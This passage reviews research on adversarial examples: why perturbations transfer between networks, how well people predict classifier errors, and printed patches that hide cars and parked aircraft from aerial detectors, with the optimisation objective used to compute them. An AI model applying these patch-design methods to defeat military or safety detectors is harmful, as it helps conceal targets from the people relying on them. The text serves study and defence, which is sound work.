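A perturbation computed on one network often fools another, and short distances don't explain why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the perturbations alter patterns that help identify objects but that people don't perceive. Two networks trained on similar pictures would both learn these patterns, so altering the patterns would fool both.

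They call any quantity that one can compute from a picture a feature, for example how furry the picture looks. With two classes, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ within the permitted limit:

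$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training scores a network only on whether its labels are correct, so it does not penalize the network for using such features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contains non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict an image's label but that a small perturbation can change. They built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each picture, they chose a different class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabeled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled a cat. They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

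| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where every picture of one class was moved to the same wrong class. A network that had learned from the visible content would have labelled dogs as cats in the test too, and its accuracy would have been close to zero. The new network must have learned something else that was also present in normal pictures.

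They then trained five types of network on the fixed-rule set. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the types that scored higher on normal pictures. This fits the idea that attacks transfer between networks that use the same invisible patterns.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy in the random version to such traces. This objection is weaker for the fixed-rule version, in which the visible features of the original object all point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all wrongly labeled, and it still worked on normal pictures. He concluded that the perturbation experiment was a special case of learning from errors.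 If so, good accuracy on normal pictures doesn't by itself prove that the perturbations contain useful patterns, since the choice of wrong labels may also convey information.

The most informative objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained a target network $f$ and ten more of the same design, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. He then looked for an altered picture $x'$ that the target would give a chosen wrong label $t$, while the other ten still gave the correct label $y$:

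$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the change from the original picture stays within a fixed limit. The search succeeded almost every time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations, the new network labelled only 2.5 percent of normal pictures correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for standard perturbations. His perturbations exploited peculiarities of one network and contained nothing useful to learn.

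Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The network had to tell black pictures from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10 percent of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task even if an attacker can change every pixel value by 0.9 on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test picture when an attacker changed the values by 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

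Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. Their argument needs only some adversarial examples to come from such features, because fixing a network's peculiarities would not remove those examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later challenged how real these features are. It reports that they become largely useless in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on pictures without human labels, and that training sets containing only robust features don't make networks robust in general.

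The invisible patterns may be specific to one way of training, but people train most detectors that way, using labelled boxes. The patterns are a good explanation for Danks's remark that the conditions for an attack are unintuitive, because analysts can't predict what would disturb cues they have never seen.

### Too many features for the space

Work from 2025 looks for the cause in the way a network stores features. Inside a layer, a feature corresponds to a direction in a list of numbers. A layer with 512 numbers can keep only 512 features completely separate, but it can hold many more if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads out feature $j$, it also picks up a little of every other active feature:

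$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

In this equation, $h$ is the layer's list of numbers, $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly the picture activates it. The sum is interference, which stays small for normal pictures because they activate few features at once. But if the direction for "launcher" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, an attacker who raises each of their activations by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "launcher" without adding anything that resembles a launcher.

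Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks with artificial data, for which they could calculate the true class after any change. They predicted the best perturbation from the overlaps alone, then compared it with the one a gradient attack found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When they gave the network enough room to keep all classes separate, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

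Gorton and Lewis reached a similar result with 100 features in a layer of 20 numbers. More superposition made the network more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped once, when the features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples in turn reduced the superposition.

The evidence from real image classifiers is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network, and attacked them. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. When the layer used only two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between prediction and attack was 0.89, but the network labelled just 58.7 percent of normal pictures correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and the correlation fell to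 0.16. The explanation therefore worked best on a network too inaccurate for practical use. Without a narrow layer, the researchers obtained correlations of up to 0.79 by strengthening a common training setting that keeps the weights small.

Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in versions of ResNet18, a photograph classifier, that had been hardened against attack. They could not change the superposition directly to test whether the vulnerability would change with it.

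The newer papers favour different causes. Salvatore and colleagues argue for geometry, while Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, and expect other causes to matter too. They think near-linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the primary cause, makes gradient attacks possible, while overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive. A mixture of causes fits the evidence best, because Nakkiran and Ilyas each produced adversarial examples that the other's explanation doesn't cover.

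### Texture, shape and background

Networks rely on some cues that people can see but would not use. Such a cue, often called a shortcut, goes with the right label in the training pictures but has no necessary connection with the object. For instance, aeroplanes usually appear against a blue background, so Nakkiran thinks it plausible that an attack could make a network more likely to label a picture of a dog "plane" partly by making the picture bluer.

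*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9 percent probability, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. Across many such pictures, networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed the texture, whereas people followed the shape. The same type of network learned to use shape when it was trained on pictures with altered textures.

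Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the second object's texture also covered the background of the mixed pictures and included parts of that object's outline. A network that follows the stronger signal in such a picture may not depend on texture in a normal one. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

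A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy on images with the texture smoothed away. It kept 83 percent on images cut into a three-by-three grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as a wheel or an ear, it kept only 28 percent. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62 percent in the same test.

This method measures dependence more directly, and its results cast doubt on a general preference for texture. That doubt applies less clearly to satellite and aerial images, because Burgert and colleagues also found that models for these images relied more on texture than models for everyday photographs did. Mud, snow and netting change a vehicle's texture, so the older warning may still apply to military detectors.

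The shortcut explanation comes closest to giving a usable list of weak points, since a tester can cover the background or blur the texture and see how the network's output changes. But such a list goes out of date. In 2018, texture would have been at the top. In experiments from 2025, the same type of network relied far more on local shape than on texture, and newer training methods removed much of that weakness too.

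### Why a known cause does not give a list of triggers

A network can handle two conditions separately but fail when they are combined. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy pictures, and it labelled 57 percent correctly under the strongest noise in a standard benchmark. Its accuracy was only 10 percent on the benchmark's published copies of those pictures, which had been compressed as JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference. On the benchmark's test of JPEG compression alone, the same classifier averaged 63.6 percent. Without any attacker's involvement, its label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99 percent confidence to "submarine" with 52 percent.

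That benchmark contains 15 kinds of disturbance at five levels each, or 75 conditions. Two kinds can be combined in 2,625 ways and three in 56,875, not counting changes to the object, the camera angle or the background. A list of single triggers would show tolerable scores for noise and compression separately but omit the drop to 10 percent when the two are combined.

A complete search for computed perturbations is impractical even for one picture. Ford and colleagues note that finding the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in all cases as networks grow. The army can run an attack on its own detector and record the errors, but each error is specific to one picture and one version of the detector.

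A retrained network may have different weak points. Nakkiran measured how often adversarial examples for one network produced the same wrong label in a freshly trained copy with the same design and training data. The standard attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on the original and 52.1 percent on the copy. An attack he designed not to transfer succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on the original and 0.8 percent on the copy. Almost all the weak points this second attack exploited were absent from the copy, which presumably had others, since each network has many of its own.

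This is harder on the defender, who has to worry about both kinds of change, while an attacker can concentrate on the kind that transfers. Still, even the standard attack lost almost half its successes against a copy of the network that differed only in its random start, so frequent retraining would also make an attacker's preparations less reliable.

Attempts to fix a network can also move its weak points. Adding adversarial examples to the training data usually makes a network harder to fool with small perturbations. Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way also coped better with blur and noise. But it did much worse on images with heavy fog, and its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55.3 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the ordinary network.

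Accuracy is a poor guide to whether two networks share weak points. In the artificial task used by Stevinson and colleagues, all the networks were right more than 95 percent of the time. Attacks transferred between networks with different random starts in 5 percent of cases when the inputs were unrelated to one another, 33 percent when some inputs regularly occurred in pairs, and 98 percent when correlations linked all the classes. The overlap in weak points therefore depends on the structure of the training data, and outsiders can only guess at that structure when the imagery is classified.

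Someone who has found a weak point still may not know what the network will call the object. With random noise added, the network labelled the panda a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials. When Ford and colleagues attacked the same picture without choosing a label, the network labelled it an "indri" at a distance of 0.024 from the original, about eight times closer than the poodle they had found. The label depends on which boundary the change crosses, which helps explain Danks's warning that a system's response to an attack is hard to predict.

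The wrong labels are partly predictable, though. When Stevinson and colleagues retrained their image classifiers from new random starts, the overlaps between classes stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay closer together. An army could use such overlaps to judge that its detector is more likely to confuse a truck with a launcher than with a ship, but not to predict which truck it will misidentify or under what conditions.

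## Why people misjudge what a vision system will get wrong

If nobody can list a detector's weak points in advance, the people who work with it have to rely on their own sense of where it will fail. Danks's remark that the conditions for an attack are unintuitive implies that this sense is unreliable. The remark contains two claims, that people don't see what misleads a model and that they can't predict which pictures it will get wrong. Experiments have tested both, mostly on volunteers recruited online.

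### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants saw images that had fooled a classifier and guessed the label it had given. Many of the images were abstract patterns that an earlier team's program had evolved until a classifier confidently labelled them "bagel" or "pinwheel".

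In the first experiment, participants chose between the classifier's label for a pattern and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked the classifier's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also did better than guessing when all 48 labels were on the screen and when the researchers asked them what the picture showed. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

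Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounded. For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported how many participants did better than chance, not how often they were right. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the classifier once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, a group of blindfolded people would score

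$$P(\text{2 or more}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{exactly 1}) \approx 26\% + 19\% = 45\%$$

The reported figures were 88 and 90 percent, but none of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the classifier on half the images. The table compares the original measure with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

| What people saw | What they chose from | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
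|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, giving their own answer | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
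| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with one altered corner | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a computed texture | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

A rough correction for lucky guesses makes the rows easier to compare. Suppose a person knows the machine's label for a share $q$ of the images and guesses on the rest. If average agreement is $a$ and guessing alone would give $g$, then

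$$q = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

This estimate is 48 percent for the first row, 19 percent for the textured objects, and 8 percent for the choice among 48 labels. The textured objects are the closest test of Danks's example of a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle, since they included a turtle and kept their wrong labels from several viewpoints. The estimate suggests that people could tell how the classifier had labelled about one in five of these objects.

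Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or outline. For example, an orange curve that the classifier labelled a volcano looks more like a volcano than a computer keyboard. The researchers therefore changed the alternatives to lighter, missile and table lamp, which can all include a glowing curve. Across ten patterns, people chose the classifier's label 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent when they were similar, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also used a gradient attack to make their own images resembling static. People agreed with the classifier on these only at chance level, and no single image had agreement reliably above chance.

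These results matter for a detector of military vehicles, which typically chooses from a short list of labels. A short list should make it easier for people to guess the detector's answer, as Zhou and Firestone point out for altered speed-limit signs. But tanks, trucks and launchers share colours and outlines, so the analyst's task resembles the harder version, in which people did little better than chance.

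Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could guess the label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel. They expected people to do better with attacks that work in the physical world, because a pattern that a camera can pick up and that fools several models tends to look like the thing they mistake it for. Dujmović and colleagues tested part of this idea with 20 images, choosing ones that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when they were similar. The images loosely resembled their labels, but not closely enough for people to pick the right label from similar ones.

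### Changes that affect people too

A perturbation might also change what people see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 participants and photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbage. They added a stage to each of ten networks that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, then computed targeted perturbations on all ten together. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels, which people can easily see. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" and "dog".

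Any visible noise might cause mistakes in such a brief view, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This left it just as strong but almost harmless to networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with it than with the flipped one. The researchers also showed pictures for which neither button was right, such as an aeroplane altered to make networks label it "dog". Participants pressed the button for the attacker's chosen label more than half the time, so the perturbation influenced which answer they gave as well as making the picture harder to recognise.

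The effect on people was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped version. The number of participants and the group sizes suggest that this figure comes from the same sessions as Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. By comparison, Elsayed and colleagues' attacks succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time against two networks that they had not used to compute the changes. They also found that people with no time limit generally still saw the original object.

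Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 grey levels. In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might have a perturbation aimed at "cat" and the other a perturbation aimed at "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks and the more truck-like copy in others. This rules out that they simply picked the more distorted copy, because they would then have chosen the same one in both cases.

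With changes of 2 grey levels, people chose the copy that the attacker intended in 52 percent of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes chose it in 85.3 percent. The human bias was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change. But when people only had to say what an altered picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 grey levels.

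Adversarial perturbations therefore do affect people, but only slightly. To an analyst with time to look at a picture, an altered truck still looks like a truck. The effect also doesn't help anyone spot an attack, because a bias of two percentage points, measured over hundreds of people, is far too small to notice in a single picture.

### Forecasting a classifier's mistakes

An analyst who sees the truck correctly still has to know when to distrust the detector. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people can predict a classifier's answers, in a study at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The classifier sorted pictures, mostly of sport, into "baseball" and "not baseball". The 149 online participants saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then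 learned what the classifier had answered.

The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so a person who always expected it to be right would score 14. Participants who saw only the pictures did worse, averaging 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8.

These scores don't show that the participants knew nothing. Someone who can tell which pictures show baseball gains a point for every error correctly predicted and loses one for every false alarm. If $h$ is the number of errors predicted and $m$ the number of false alarms, the score is

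$$14 + h - m$$

The classifier failed on 6 of the 20 pictures, so a person who predicted no errors would score 14. To beat that score, a person has to be right about more than half of the errors they predict. Picking pictures at random would be right only 30 percent of the time. The participants may have done somewhat better than that and still scored below 14. False alarms would be even harder to avoid with a detector that fails less often.

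In the last two blocks, Glasgow and colleagues helped about half of the participants by showing, under each picture, the four pictures that the classifier's internal features placed closest to it. Average scores rose to 13.9 and then 14.3, both significantly higher than without help. Always trusting the classifier would have scored 14. The help worked when most of the four neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier would choose, and misled people when few did. The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately picked many pictures whose neighbours came from the other class.

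Unexpectedly, participants who saw the neighbours also became worse at recognising baseball themselves, with accuracy falling from 98.9 percent in the first block to 92.4 and 93.4 percent. On one picture, 56 percent of them gave the right answer, compared with 99 percent of those who saw the picture alone. Information meant to help people predict the classifier's answers had moved some people's own answers closer to the classifier's. This differs from over-trust in a machine's advice, because the participants did not know the classifier's answer when they gave their own.

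Some of the better forecasters revised their idea of which cues the classifier used. One had expected it to use bats and gloves, but decided after some practice that the field and the uniforms mattered more. People can see those cues but would not normally rely on them. An operator might learn such cues the same way, if the feedback comes quickly and the software doesn't change.

Experiments differ on whether other kinds of explanation help. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the examples and see how the model's prediction and the explanation changed. When they later predicted the model's output, they did only slightly better than random guessing, and the explanations did not improve their predictions, even for simple linear models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a more favourable result from a study by Hase and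 Bansal. LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an input influenced the output, raised people's accuracy to 81.9 percent, a gain more than twice as large as the other explanations produced. Yet *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites the same study as an earlier negative finding. Explanations can evidently help with some models and tasks, but an army would have to test them on its operators before assuming that they would help with its own detector.

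### Expectations based on human ability

People tend to predict a machine's errors from what they know of human abilities. If a colleague can identify a launcher under camouflage netting in a blurred picture, it is sensible to expect her to recognise one parked in the open, because people who can do the harder task can almost always do the easier one. An observer who applies the same reasoning to a detector assumes that pictures easy for people are also easy for the detector.

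In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logical reasoning. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, but when people did, their revisions followed patterns that a program could partly predict.

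This habit can make a better model perform worse in use. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ is right on case $x$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of its work that people assign to such cases after seeing what it can do. Its success in use is then

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Suppose one detector finds vehicles only on open roads, while another also finds them under netting but fails when there is snow on the ground. An officer who has seen the first detector's limits uses it only on open roads, where it is always right. The same officer sees the second detector find vehicles under netting, assumes it will also work in snow, and uses it equally often on open roads, under netting and in snow. The second detector is then right two-thirds of the time, although it can do everything the first can and more.

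Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models did worse on the questions people would choose for them, because a short exchange left people overconfident about what else the models could do. The experiment used only text questions, so it is indirect evidence about vision. But Glasgow and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people assumed an image classifier sees in some of the same ways they do, as one would expect if the habit extends to images.

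### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

Judging a detector by human standards would work well enough if it failed on the pictures that people also find hard. Researchers usually measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance, the measure is

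$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a person and a model are each right on 90 percent of pictures, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of them. If half of the model's errors fall on pictures that the person also gets wrong, they agree on 90 percent, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If all their errors coincide, κ is 1.

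*LAION-C* (2025), a test of models on pictures unlike those they were trained on, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people. In that range, the model in the 90 percent example would share about a quarter to half of its errors with the person. Someone who relied on their own sense of difficulty to predict the model's errors would then miss at least half of them.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, analysed how people and models recognised objects in pictures with blur, noise, low contrast and other distortions. They grouped the distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy, so that they could compare conditions that were similarly hard for people. In almost every comparison, two people shared more errors than a person and a model did. Human accuracy also varied less between kinds of distortion, while models did unexpectedly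 well on some kinds and very badly on others.

Models trained on both pictures and text failed most like people, though the models in this comparison were fairly old, such as early CLIP encoders. Among the others, convolutional networks, the older standard design, failed more like people than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, but less like people under severe distortion. A reviewer who had learned which errors a model makes on slightly hazy pictures could therefore be wrong about its errors in thick haze.

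Newer models narrow the gap in some tasks. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had error consistency with people as high as that between one person and another. The other 30 had a median of 78 percent of the human level. Several of them were about as accurate as the top four, so accuracy alone did not distinguish the two groups.

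A low κ is harder to interpret when a model is very accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy nears 100 percent. Suppose people are right on 75 percent of pictures, a model is right on 99 percent, and people also miss every picture the model misses. Observed agreement is 76 percent and chance agreement is 74.5 percent, so κ is only 0.06. Yet the model fails only on pictures that people find hard, as a human supervisor would expect. This effect may account for some of the shortfall among the 30 models, but it can't explain the differences between models of equal accuracy.

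Silhouettes are also a narrow test. Athreya and Malladi gave the models three other tasks, such as picking the odd colour out of three, and models that ranked high on one task often ranked much lower on another. The results for chart reading are less favourable. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on all six tests, every model's errors were much less similar to people's than different groups of people's errors were to each other's. Those models were older, and included OpenAI's GPT-4V.

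A model's errors can be unlike a person's and still follow a pattern. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested recent vision-language models on 300 pictures, asking them to follow paths and report a sequence of eight colours, and ran each model three times. The models tended to fail on the same pictures every time. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5 percent of the time, and for GLM-4.6V the figure was 74.3 percent. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this. A user could in principle learn to expect such errors from long experience with one version of a model, but not by judging which pictures look difficult.

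None of these studies tested imagery analysts or soldiers, or asked people to forecast where a vision-language model would fail. The forecasting experiment closest to military work used members of the public and pictures of baseball. Analysts know overhead images far better than those participants did, and they may spend months with the same detector. But the baseball participants learned the classifier's answer within seconds and could usually see for themselves whether it was right, while an analyst looking at a few dark pixels on a road may never find out what the object was.

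## Printed patterns, paint and radar reflectors seen from the air

An attacker who can't reach the image file can still change what the sensor records. An attack on a camera usually involves putting a printed or painted adversarial patch on or near a vehicle, while an attack on radar involves adding metal that returns a strong echo. These attacks don't require breaking into a military network, but the attacker can't set the pixels directly, because the printer, sunlight, air and camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the detector.

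### What distance and light do to a pattern

Distance matters most, because a camera averages everything that falls within one pixel. Suppose that each pixel covers $g$ metres at the distance of the target. A flat patch $w$ metres wide, which the camera sees at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, then spans about

$$N = \frac{w \cos\theta}{g}$$

pixels in the direction in which it looks squashed. A good commercial satellite picture has pixels about 30 centimetres across. From directly overhead, a poster 1.2 metres wide on the roof of a car fills four pixels by four. From 60 degrees off the vertical, it fills four by two. However finely the attacker computed the pattern, the detector receives 8 to 16 blocks of averaged colour. A drone that flies low enough for each pixel to cover one centimetre records the same poster with 120 pixels across.

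The attacker can't choose the camera's height or angle, because the other side flies it. Printers also can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and bright sun, shade and dust shift the printed colours further. In an early test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone and found that the attack had become weaker.

### Computing one pattern for many views

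Researchers try to compensate by optimising the patch across many simulated views. A program pastes the patch onto vehicles in overhead photographs, randomly resizes and rotates it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then runs the detector, adjusts the patch's colours slightly to lower the detector's score, and repeats the process with new views.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used an objective that is typical of attacks meant to hide something:

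$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\max S(t(x,P))\right] + \delta \, \text{NPS}(P) + \gamma \, \text{TV}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $x$ is a photograph, $t$ is one random simulated view, and $S$ is the set of scores the detector gives to its boxes. The first term is the highest of those scores, averaged over photographs and views. If even the highest score is low, the detector detects no objects.

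The second term, the non-printability score, measures how far each colour in the patch is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine speckle that a distant camera would blur away. $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on these two terms. The attacker accepts a pattern that is less effective on screen because it is more likely to work outdoors.

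Because this objective doesn't specify a wrong label, it can make a detector miss a truck but can't make it report the truck as a launcher.

### Parked aircraft on a screen

The Netherlands' defence ministry and the research organisation TNO worked together on an early military version, described in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020). Camouflage nets are awkward to use on large objects such as aircraft, so the researchers asked whether a patch covering a small part of a parked plane could hide the whole plane. They assumed a human operator would see only what the detector had found.

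The researchers pasted patches onto planes in satellite and Google Earth images, then ran YOLOv2, from a family of fast object detectors, on the results. They measured average precision, which is mAP for a single kind of object. They treated the detector's findings in the original images as correct, so the starting value was 100 percent by definition. Because any patch hides part of the plane, they also tested patches of random noise as a comparison.

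A computed patch one-fifth as wide and one-fifth as high as the box around the plane covers 4 percent of that box. It lowered average precision to 5.6 percent, but random noise of the same size lowered it to 52.3 percent, so about half of the damage came from covering the plane with anything at all. A patch half as wide and half as high as the box gave a clearer result, with average precision of 94.0 percent for noise and 37.8 percent for the computed pattern. Placing the larger patch next to the plane still left average precision at 83.3 percent.

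The large pattern also lost about half of its advantage over noise when Adhikari and colleagues shrank it to half its width, even on a screen. At its original size, it lowered average precision by about 47 points more than noise did. At half width, the same size as the small pattern, the difference was 23.6 points. The pattern they had computed for the small size from the start lowered average precision by 56.2 points more than noise did.

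They hadn't printed a patch, but thought a real one would probably have a similar effect because printed patterns had hidden people from detectors at ground level, where distances are much shorter.

A patch that fools one detector may be conspicuous to another. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, digitally overlaid ten published patches on satellite pictures and trained a second detector to find them. On 1,029 test pictures it reached an F1 score of 0.999. This score combines the share of patches found, $R$, with the share of alarms that are correct, $P$:

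$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A value this close to 1 means that the second detector missed almost no patches and raised almost no false alarms. Van Etten asks whether such patches count as camouflage, since an analyst who learns of a strange coloured square on an airfield will want to know why it is there. But the second detector was trained on the same ten patterns it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it would find a new pattern, or a printed patch in poor light. When Adhikari and colleagues made the small patch less visible by limiting it to duller colours, it lost much of its effect.

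### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues tested the patches outdoors against YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had adapted to find cars in aerial images. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They put printed patches the size of a large poster on the roofs of three cars. In some tests they instead laid printed strips on the ground around a car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern.

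For each car, they divided the average detection score in the frames with the patch by the average in the frames without it:

$$\text{score ratio} = \frac{\text{mean score with the patch}}{\text{mean score without it}}$$

A ratio of 0.2 means that the car's score fell to a fifth of its original value. The table compares the results for printed patterns with those for random patterns, which were tested only on screen.

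| Place and height | Patch | Score left, printed patch | Score left, random pattern on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | On the roof | 20–34% | 71% |
| Side street, 40 m | Strips on the ground | 43% and 75% | 78% |
| Car park, 60 m | On the roof | 21%, 51% and 75% | 49% |

The practical effect of a ratio depends on the threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the software discards everything below 0.5, reducing the score to 34 percent of normal brings it down to 0.31, and the car disappears from the operator's screen. At 75 percent, the score is 0.68 and the operator still sees the car.

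The roof patches in the side street are good evidence that a printed pattern can hide a car from a detector at 40 metres. The car park results, at 60 metres, are weaker evidence. Two of the three cars there kept at least as much of their detection score as cars covered with random patterns did in the digital tests. This comparison is rough, because the digital figures average the loss car by car, while the printed ones compare two sets of video frames. Du and colleagues didn't test random patterns on real cars, so part of the effect in the car park may come simply from covering the roof.

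The ground strips show the risk of relying on digital tests. In those tests, they were the most effective design in the side street, reducing scores by 81 percent on average, compared with 71 percent for roof patches. Outdoors, they did worse than the roof patches on both cars.

The attackers also had advantages an enemy would seldom have. They knew the detector's weights, and they computed each patch from 500 to 780 photographs of the street or car park where they would use it, taken from the height at which they would later film.

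### RAND's Jeep in the desert

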